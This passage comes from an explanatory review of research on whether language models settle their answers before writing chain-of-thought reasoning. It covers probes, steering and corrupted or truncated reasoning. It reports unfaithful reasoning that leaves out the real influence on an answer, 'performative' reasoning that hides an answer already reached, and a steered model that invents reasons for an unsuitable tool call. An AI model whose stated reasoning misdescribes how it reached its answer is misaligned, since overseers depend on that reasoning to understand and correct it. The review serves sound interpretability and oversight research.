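The probes predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social questions, 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Overall, written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logic, so Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out their logic answers while writing.

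The differences between models on the logic task complicate this explanation:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.78 |

Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were the easiest to predict before it reasoned. A likely reason is that a model that reasons well usually reaches the correct answer, which depends only on the question, and the hidden state already contains information about the question. Poor reasoning makes answers depend partly on chance, which no probe can predict.

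Gemma 2 9B's logic answers were therefore fairly predictable, but not settled, before it wrote its reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points, so its immediate answers could have matched its reasoned ones on at most 76% of the questions. The probe's AUC of 0.88 corresponds to about 80% accuracy if "yes" and "no" are equally common and the probe's scores for them follow bell curves of equal width. This conversion is rough, but 80% is above the 76% limit, which suggests that the probe was detecting more than the answer the model would have given immediately.

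### Steering models towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly and used the direction found by the probe to steer the models towards the wrong answer. They report that this changed the answer in more than half of cases. That rate alone is weak evidence, because a model so disrupted that it was guessing would also get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong. Random vectors of the same length approached this rate when the steering was strong.

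The comparison with random vectors is more informative. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than random vectors did for every model and task. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors had less effect on these larger models. Strong steering also left many responses without a readable answer, so the team had to end most series of tests early.

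The reasoning that accompanied the changed answers often went wrong in one of two ways. In *confabulation*, the reasoning included a false statement that supported the new answer. In one prompt, Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but the steered model wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and accepted the statement that Ada came first. In *non-entailment*, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One steered response repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

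The team had another model, GPT-5-mini, label the responses. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as hallucination, the team's term for responses with both faults. GPT-5-mini gave the same label 81.5% of the time when it repeated the task, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But if more than half of the changed answers came with reasoning that was both false and illogical, steering probably damaged the models' reasoning as well as redirecting it.

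### Choosing whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied *reasoning models*, which are trained to write extended reasoning before responding. The models could call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. The study tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, in which some requests suited the available tools and others did not.

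A probe applied just before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped noticeably about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The dip might mean that the reasoning had reopened the choice, or only that the information was harder to read at that point. The researchers trained a separate probe at each position, and a model can still draw on hidden states from earlier positions, so the information may not have been lost.

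The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the first prediction was wrong about the model's initial leaning or the reasoning changed that leaning.

The researchers then steered each model towards calling a tool on 100 requests where it had not called one, and away from it on 100 requests where it had. At the strongest setting, this changed the choice in the following share of cases:

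| Model and test set | Steered towards a tool call | Steered away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size that separates "true" from "false" in logic puzzles, and it changed none of the choices. This is a stricter control than a random vector because the model already uses the true-false direction for something. The result shows that the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

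The models often produced reasons for the changed choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on a category for 161 of the choices that flipped towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model invented supporting facts or noticed a problem and dismissed it on weak grounds. The judges also agreed on a category for 88 flips away from a tool call. The model invented support in only four of these, but it wavered or deliberated for much longer in 61. An unsuitable tool call may require made-up details, whereas a model can avoid a suitable one just by raising doubts. The judges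 knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their labels.

### When does steering take effect?

Esakkiraja and colleagues describe these results as causal support for a choice that exists before the reasoning, and Cox and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. But neither team steered only the state before the reasoning. Cox's team added their vector at every token after the prompt and never changed the state that the probe had read at the colon. Esakkiraja's team added theirs both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote its response.

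In both experiments, the push continued while the model reasoned and produced its final answer. The results therefore show that the direction can influence the answer at some stage, but not that the model's original state before the reasoning had that influence.

This weakens Cox and colleagues' argument from non-entailment. They reason that if a model writes correct premises and still gives the wrong answer, the steering must have reached the answer by a route that bypassed the reasoning. This may be true of the steered response. But the vector was pushing towards "no" while the model wrote that the statement about the limes was implausible. Without that push, the model might have answered from its reasoning.

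Some of the tool results suggest that steering worked partly through the reasoning. Steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on When2Call changed 62% of choices when the model wrote reasoning, but 29% when it responded directly. The other three comparisons for this model differed in the same direction. If the reasoning had no effect on the choice, steering the model while it reasoned should not have changed more choices than steering it only while it responded. However, the direct choices may have been harder to change for some other reason.

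A cleaner experiment would add the vector only at the last token of the prompt and then let the model reason without interference. If the answer changed, the state before the reasoning would have influenced it. To test whether that influence passed through the written reasoning, researchers could give the text to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy also gave the new answer, the text would be enough to carry the influence, as in the chain from precursor to deliberation to choice. If the copy gave the original answer, the influence would have bypassed the text, as in the fork.

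A failed attempt at steering is also hard to interpret. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) checked their method by trying to change the answer just before the model wrote it. The method changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from their steering experiment. Without such a check, researchers might take the method's failure as evidence that the hidden state has no effect.

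### Could someone predict the answer from the question alone?

Neither of the two main experiments compares its probe with a classifier given only the text of the prompt. Such a classifier might do well on some of the tasks. For example, one anachronism question describes someone speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and a program that only counted words could learn that "iPhone" usually indicates an anachronism. It would do worse on the logic questions, because their answers depend on how the premises combine. The probes also did worst on the logic questions.

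The tool requests may contain similar clues. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so a tool call is unlikely. The BFCL set takes requests that fit the tools from one source and requests that do not from another, so any difference in style could reveal the likely choice.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier trained on the prompt's text and a guesser that always picks the more common outcome. Text classifiers can be hard to beat. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word-frequency classifiers detected sycophantic responses with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below probes on the hidden states. However, these classifiers read finished responses, which probably contain more clues than a question does.

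In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) compared a probe with a text-only classifier before the model began reasoning. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, barely above the text-only classifier's 0.631. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. In that version, the probe scored 0.997 at the prompt, compared with 0.621 for text alone. The probe could therefore detect a choice that was already available, but it found little sign of one when the model was about to reason.

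Even a probe that clearly beats a text classifier may be detecting something other than the model's choice. A hidden state could represent which answer is correct, or facts the model will later use to work it out. When a model is right nearly 90% of the time, its answers and the correct ones are mostly the same, so a probe trained on either will predict both. Questions the model gets wrong can show which one the probe predicts. Han and colleagues found 102 such questions when they tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice problems. On these, their probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. But that probe used hidden states recorded during the reasoning, so probes applied before the reasoning need the same test.

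For very easy questions, the distinction may not matter. Cox and colleagues checked which words their probe directions corresponded to and found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. They suggest that the probes detect these concepts rather than a stored message such as "my answer is A". Once a model has represented the iPhone sentence as impossible, it has little left to work out.

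A precursor may also reflect a default answer that reasoning can override. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used a second language model, trained to describe hidden states in words, to examine the state shortly before the recommendation. Its descriptions indicated "walk" in five of six runs that ended with "drive". Six runs are very few, and the second model's performance depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to it. If the result holds, the early state reflected the model's usual recommendation even in runs where it went on to recommend driving.

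A probe that reads a model partway through its reasoning can also pick up what the model is about to write next instead of its final answer. Han and colleagues tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. Their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, which is close to chance. In an exploratory test, they replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. This changed the next name in 70% of cases, but the final answer in only 0.5%. On the multiple-choice problems, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned. The puzzle and multiple-choice tests differed in too many ways for the team to tell why.

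### Forecasts with and without reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to forecast news events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The prompt usually included several news articles. To find out what a 32-billion-weight model would answer without reasoning, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section and had it answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

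The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the about 300 questions in the main set, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. The model stated nearly the same confidence with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that most of the forecast is fixed before the reasoning begins.

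The conclusion is reasonable for many of these questions, but with a 67% match, a third of the answers still differed. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because a smaller model from the same family often answered the same question differently even when it reasoned each time. Matching answers also do not rule out that the reasoning had an effect when it was present. Someone who guesses a sum correctly and then works it out on paper may still rely on the written result.

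The news articles help to explain why reasoning added so little. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and 26% to 33% when they did not. In the first case, the model mainly had to pick out the answer, and in the second, more reasoning could not supply the missing evidence.

The researchers used this to save computation. A simple classifier checked how the model's probability was spread over possible immediate answers, and let the model skip its reasoning when one answer was clearly the most probable. This cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

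They also tested whether the smaller model's reasoning reflected the evidence behind its forecasts. They removed one article at a time, in 1,303 tests. In 460 of these, the model's stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of the 460 (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it usually did between runs. The researchers call this stealth influence. But they averaged only three responses for each version of a prompt. If the stated probability varied between responses with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such averages would vary by

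0.1 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.08

so a shift of more than 0.05 would happen by chance about half the time. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be noise. The comparison of reasoning was also crude, since it measured shared words and letter sequences and could miss a small change that mattered.

The model mentioned fake evidence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article, the model adopted its claim and mentioned the article on 81% of 489 questions. It adopted the claim without mentioning the article on 2.5%.

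### Predicting the answer or predicting success

Sarfati's team also trained probes, but these predicted whether the forecast would be correct, not what it would be. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. A probe can predict that a model will probably be wrong even if the model has not settled on an answer, just as a teacher can expect a student to fail a hard exam question without knowing what the student will write.

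David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave 1,500 math problems to two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an average AUC of 0.84 whether the answer would be correct. David takes this as evidence that the models assess their chances of success early on.

The difficulty of the problems could explain much of the result. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones but only 32.1% of the hard ones. Of the problems it solved, 72.6% were therefore easy, compared with 18.0% of those it got wrong. A classifier that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUC of

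(1 + 0.726 − 0.180) / 2 ≈ 0.77

without reading any hidden state. Within each group, the probe's AUC at four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so it detected something beyond this simple split. But each group still contained easier and harder problems. David's own comparison used only the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token, which together reached 0.59 at best.

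Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested difficulty more directly in a small model that passes each token through its layers four times. A probe of the model's hidden states predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.758, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The model's confidence in its own tokens gave only 0.515. On a second set of puzzles, simple facts about the question and token confidence together predicted success about as well (0.681) as the hidden states did (0.683). Adding the hidden states to those facts raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

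Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A classifier given only the words in those 48 tokens did so in 75%. The early reasoning contained a clue to whether the answer would be correct, but it was visible in the text. Further checks suggested that the probe was mainly detecting runs where the model would soon rush to a wrong answer.

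Neither Kirin's early signal nor a similar one in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proved useful for correcting mistakes. Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers by steering failed. In the 2026 paper, a probe could predict from the first step of reasoning whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.79, but four different ways of intervening on the hidden states failed to fix the errors. Such signals may reveal errors without causing them, so changing the signals would not fix the errors. The methods may also have been too crude to work.

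### From small open models to frontier models

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, and most had fewer than 10 billion. The companies that make the most capable models keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot run the same tests. Those models are also trained to write much longer reasoning than the few sentences that Cox and colleagues' models wrote.

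One test suggests that this training matters. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms. Steering changed hardly any answers on any task, including anachronisms, where the direction predicted the answer well. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Yet Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict the same model's tool calls before it reasoned, so the result depends on the task as well as the model.

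Task difficulty is probably an important part of this. Han and colleagues gave a 4-billion-weight model puzzles with several rules to follow. It solved almost 99% of them with written reasoning, but a probe used before the reasoning began could predict its answers no better than chance. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two Qwen models were right only 1.5% of the time when they had to answer school mathematics problems before any reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise found that hidden states early in the reasoning contain little information about the later steps.

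A frontier model can presumably answer many questions immediately that a small model has to work through, so its answers to those questions may be settled earlier. But people also give frontier models much harder problems, and the first hidden state is unlikely to contain the result of a long calculation. We should therefore not expect a single figure for how often frontier models settle on an answer before they reason.

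## Cutting short and editing an AI system's written reasoning

Probing or steering a model before it starts reasoning doesn't show whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the text off, damaging it or having the model write it again, while keeping the question and the model the same. This is close to the imagined coin test on people's deliberation.

### Four ways to interfere with the text

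| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reasoning partway and force an answer | The missing text would probably have mattered | The text so far, or the question alone, was enough |
| Delete or corrupt a step | The answer depended on the step, or the damage confused the model | The model ignored the step, repaired it, or found the same information elsewhere |
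| Replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots | The content probably mattered | The model didn't need the content, but may have needed the extra computation |
| Regenerate the reasoning from a given step | The answer depended on what the model happened to write there | The model reaches the same answer by different routes |

Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer shows what the model would answer at that point, although it might have changed its answer if it had kept reasoning. Corrupting a step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, tests whether the model uses what it wrote. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

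Filler, such as a row of dots, separates the content of a model's reasoning from the computation that goes with it. A model does more computation with every extra token, so the dots allow more computation but provide no intermediate results to read. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports that researchers have trained models to use meaningless pause tokens in this way.

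Regenerating a sentence avoids unnatural text, because the model might have written the replacement anyway. Suppose 90 of 100 continuations end in answer B when the original sentence stays, but only 40 of 100 do when the model writes a different sentence there. The original sentence then raised the chance of B by about 50 percentage points.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning, inserted the marker that ends it, and had them answer at once. They also forced an answer before any reasoning. This gave a series of answers for each question, and the researchers looked for the last point at which the answer changed. The table shows how often it never changed, so that the model gave the same answer with no reasoning, partial reasoning and full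 reasoning:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 68% | 56% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 60% | 75% |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 19% | 31% | 10% |

The stability of the tool choices fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that probes can often predict tool calls before any reasoning.

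Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions. This figure depends on the mix of tasks, because the model changed its answer on about 80% of the maths problems, but the sample contained twice as many tool choices as maths problems. The 32% also seems to leave out brief flips, where the answer changed for a few sentences and then changed back. Including them raises the figure to about 37%.

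After its answer changed for the last time, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average. The researchers call this text redundant, but they could identify the last change only after the reasoning had ended. If a model checks its work and finds a mistake, the answer changes, so the only checks left after the last change are those that changed nothing. Checking the front door every night is useful because it is sometimes open, even though the checks that find it locked could be called redundant afterwards.

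A fairer test is whether a model can stop early without information about the rest of its reasoning. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of a sentence, whether the current answer would be the final one. Stopping when the probe's confidence was high saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question and lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

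Accuracy on the maths problems fell much further when more of the reasoning was cut. With a probe trained on that task, cutting 41% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, cutting 68% lowered it by 29, and removing all the reasoning lowered it by 60. On the multiple-choice questions, removing all the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 15 points. The maths problems therefore required the earlier part of the reasoning, but often not the later part.

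### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also forced an answer after each sentence, but measured how confident the model was in it. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. If *p*ᵢ is the model's confidence after sentence *i*, the contribution of that sentence is

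Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest Δ. For example, if confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.22, 0.25, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95 after each of five sentences, the boundary is the third, which raises it by 0.68.

Any rising confidence curve has a largest jump, so finding one in every piece of reasoning means little. Its size relative to the other jumps is more informative. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. After the boundary, confidence also stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. This suggests that the model usually settled on its answer abruptly.

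The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for Gemma, depending on the test set, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps *epiphenomenal*, meaning they barely change the probability of the final answer.

This claim does not apply to the steps before the boundary. The researchers analysed only cases where the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so the reasoning as a whole made a large difference in every case. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured another answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned it. Reasoning that included such a switch was about twice as long as reasoning that did not.

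To test the boundary in another way, the team changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems by between 1 and 5. In one condition they damaged only the text up to the boundary, removed the rest, and forced an answer. In the other they kept all the text and damaged only the part after the boundary. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

| Share of numbers changed | Damage before the boundary | Damage after the boundary |
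|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Damage before the boundary clearly did more harm than damage after it. But making half of the later numbers wrong changed the answer in 28% of cases, so the later text could still undo the commitment.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven. When the damage came before the boundary, the model had to answer immediately and had no chance to find the errors, whereas damage after the boundary left all the correct earlier work for it to read. The researchers could test whether the later steps serve as a safeguard by damaging an early number and then letting the model continue reasoning.

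Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to detect the boundary while the model was still writing, so it could stop there. They report that this shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible impact on performance. That figure is the highest median saving for any combination of model and test set. The detailed results for gpt-oss-20b are more modest. On one set of maths problems, stopping at the first sign of the boundary saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signs in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, the method saved 6% of the tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

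The researchers also warn against concluding that the later steps are useless. Those steps might help the model judge how confident it should be or answer a follow-up question, and the researchers' method would not detect either effect.

### Answers that the text does not yet reveal

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first used a probe that could combine hidden states from all the text so far. The second forced the model to answer immediately. The third had another language model read the reasoning so far and either name the answer the reasoning had reached or reply that it had not reached one.

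The team calls reasoning *performative* when a model is already strongly confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three started near chance accuracy and improved together.

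The researchers measured the difference in how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer as fast as the hidden states did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its hidden states even on the hard science questions.

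One knowledge question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave more than 90% confidence to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. On a question about Python, the model first favoured an answer that fitted an older version of the language. At step 38 it wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe shifted to another option at about the same time.

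Phrases such as "wait" give some indication of how uncertain a model was over a whole response, but little indication of whether it was still working out its answer at a particular moment. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to knowledge questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These responses contained less than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step as the others. But individual reversals did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. Scalena and colleagues likewise found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it.

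The team could also use the probe to decide when to stop DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI company where most of the team works, reports that stopping at 95% confidence cut token use by 68% on the knowledge questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the science questions, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy.

These results show that the text can be slow to reveal an answer. They are weaker evidence that the text has no effect, because a probe only detects information. The forced answers are stronger evidence of this, since they show that the model could often have answered the knowledge questions without most of its reasoning.

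### Easy questions, hard questions and hopeless ones

Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models of different sizes on the knowledge questions. The probe could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early in its reasoning. For smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy rose only late, presumably because the same questions were harder for them. The smaller models were also built on a different base model, so size may not be the only reason.

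Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, report that where the boundary falls depends more on the choice of model than on the difficulty of the question. This may be partly because they left out every question that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed the kind of easy question on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

An answer can also stay the same because the question is far too hard. In further tests by Datta and colleagues, the answer never changed on 39% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on 27% of problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Yet accuracy was only 5% on the exam, compared with 73% on the competition. When a model makes no progress on a question, its reasoning probably produces little that would change its first guess. A stable answer is therefore poor evidence that the model solved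 the problem early.

### Problems that models fail without written reasoning

The strongest evidence that written reasoning has an effect comes from tasks that models cannot do without it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* compared Qwen3-32B's accuracy in its normal reasoning mode and in a mode that answers directly:

| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 7s (say) in a string of digits odd or even? | 50% | 47% | 81% |
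| Does a chain of arrows lead from one point to another? | 50% | 45% | 97% |
| What is the last digit of the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list? | 10% | 8% | 95% |
| School maths word problems | 20% | 49% | 98% |
| General knowledge | 25% | 79% | 91% |
| Common sense | 20% | 78% | 82% |

On the first three tasks, the direct answers were no better than guesses. Gains like these show that writing out the reasoning improves the answers, but they don't show whether the improvement depends on the words or only on the extra computation.

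The researchers' probes suggest that the model needs the intermediate results. In the first task, each new 7 changes the answer from odd to even or back. The probes showed no sign that the models worked out the answer before writing anything, although they could in principle have done so because the prompt contains the whole string. The probability that the probes gave the eventual answer was 0.51 just after Qwen3-32B had counted the second-to-last digit and 0.94 just after it had counted the last. For a smaller model that the team had trained on the tasks, the probability likewise rose from 0.51 to 0.97.

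The researchers call this a *myopic* planning horizon, meaning the hidden states mostly support the next step or two. On knowledge and common-sense questions, the probes did pick up an early hint of the answer, but it was less accurate than the model's own direct answer. The team used this hint to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of general-knowledge questions, but never on the digit-counting task. Average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

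*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports equally large gains for smaller models. Reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school maths from 9% to 85% and its average over 25 tasks from 46% to 69%, but lowered its accuracy on film recommendations from 63% to 53%.

The same researchers got even better results without the full reasoning by changing the direction of a single hidden state just before the model answered. Average accuracy rose to 85%, with about a tenth of the tokens. They had built a separate direction for each question from hidden states in the model's own reasoning on that question, using the answer key to select the states that led to the correct answer. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy fell back to 46%. The experiment shows that one hidden state can carry what the model needs to solve a problem,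 but the model first had to write the reasoning from which the researchers took it.

### Changing or regenerating single steps

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested single steps. The researchers corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and measured how far the correct answer remained ahead of the model's next-best option. If *L* is this lead, the effect of the step is

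100 × (*L*(original) − *L*(corrupted)) / |*L*(original)|

A score of 100 means that the lead disappeared, and a negative score means that it grew. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.7, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 96.1, and Gemma 2 9B scored 61.5. On a logic task about made-up categories, the models scored 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, in the same order.

The maths scores are strong evidence that the written steps matter, though they exaggerate the role of any single step. The researchers compared complete, correct reasoning with reasoning that was wrong and incomplete, so part of the drop in scores may come from the missing steps. Cutting the text at the same place without adding an error would separate the two effects.

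The researchers interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that it computed the answer in advance and rationalised it afterwards. Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, so it may not have needed the written reasoning. But if corrupting and shortening that reasoning made the model more confident, then the reasoning affected its confidence and was not epiphenomenal.

The "decay" in the title is the finding that later steps have less influence. The researchers place the turning point 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. On the maths problems, the step with the largest effect was the fifth or sixth of eight. But on the logic task, it was the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, so their reasoning showed no decay.

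Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, report a *causal bypass*, in which the answer reaches the output by a route that avoids the reasoning. They replaced the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning, and measured how much the log-probability of a reference answer fell. They then did the same at randomly chosen tokens elsewhere in the prompt. With *D* for the drop from the reasoning tokens and *C* for the drop from the others, the influence of the reasoning is

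(*D* − *C*) / (*D* + *C*)

or zero if *C* is larger. Drops of 3 and 1, for example, give an influence of 0.5. The influence was zero for both question-answering prompts, at most 0.13 for three arithmetic prompts, and 0.37, 0.56 and zero for three logic prompts.

These results are weak evidence for a bypass, because they come from eight prompts and a model with half a billion weights. A score of zero does not necessarily show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, since both replacements could have done equal damage. Even with its reasoning intact, the model gave every reference answer a probability below one in 200,000, so the experiment measured changes in answers that the model was very unlikely to give.

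Regeneration could show more clearly which steps matter, but it takes a lot of computation. Regenerating 100 times from each of 100 sentences, with an average of 1,000 tokens left to write, would take ten million tokens for one question. Boppana and colleagues consider a thorough analysis of this kind too computationally demanding for models as large as theirs. Scalena and colleagues describe an experiment by Paul Bogdan and colleagues that needs less computation. Bogdan's team stopped a model from attending to particular sentences while it wrote later ones, and found that a few sentences had an outsized influence on the final answer.

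Scalena and colleagues also had models reason about the same question several times from the beginning. When gpt-oss-20b worked on maths problems, two attempts typically shared most of their temporary wrong answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. These wrong answers also tended to appear at similar points. Much of how the reasoning unfolds therefore seems to depend on the question rather than on chance, though the reasoning may still have an effect.

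### Text that has no effect and text that misdescribes the process

Reasoning is *causally idle* if changing it would not change the answer. It is *inaccurate* if it misdescribes how the model reached the answer. Researchers often call both unfaithful, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose that a prompt contains a hint that the answer is C. The model writes a persuasive argument for C that never mentions the hint, and then chooses C because of the argument. The argument affects the answer, since a different argument would have led to a different answer, but it is misleading because it leaves out why it favoured C. A model might also write an accurate account of a calculation that it has already finished, in which case the text would have no effect on the answer.

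Cutting or corrupting the written reasoning can show whether the model's answer depends on it. Testing whether the reasoning is accurate requires a different experiment, in which researchers change something else that might influence the answer, such as a hint in the prompt, and check whether the reasoning reflects the change. An experiment that only edits the text could show that a model relies heavily on its reasoning even if that reasoning left out the main influence on its answer.

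DeepSeek-R1's response about the "New World Order" probably has both faults. The model wrote that it had to recall the term when a probe of its hidden states already indicated an answer, and nothing it wrote afterwards changed the probe's reading. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that this model's final answer does not always follow from its reasoning. In those cases the reasoning may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have used it in a way the text does not show.

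Goodfire stresses that calling reasoning performative does not mean the model is deceiving anyone. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model. A model can earn that reward even if it keeps writing after it has an answer or describes inaccurately how it found one.

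## What the brain research does and does not imply for AI systems

Researchers can sometimes predict a choice from a person's brain activity, or from a language model's hidden states, before the person or model reports it. The parts of the two cases match only roughly:

| | Brain experiments | Language-model experiments |
|---|---|---|
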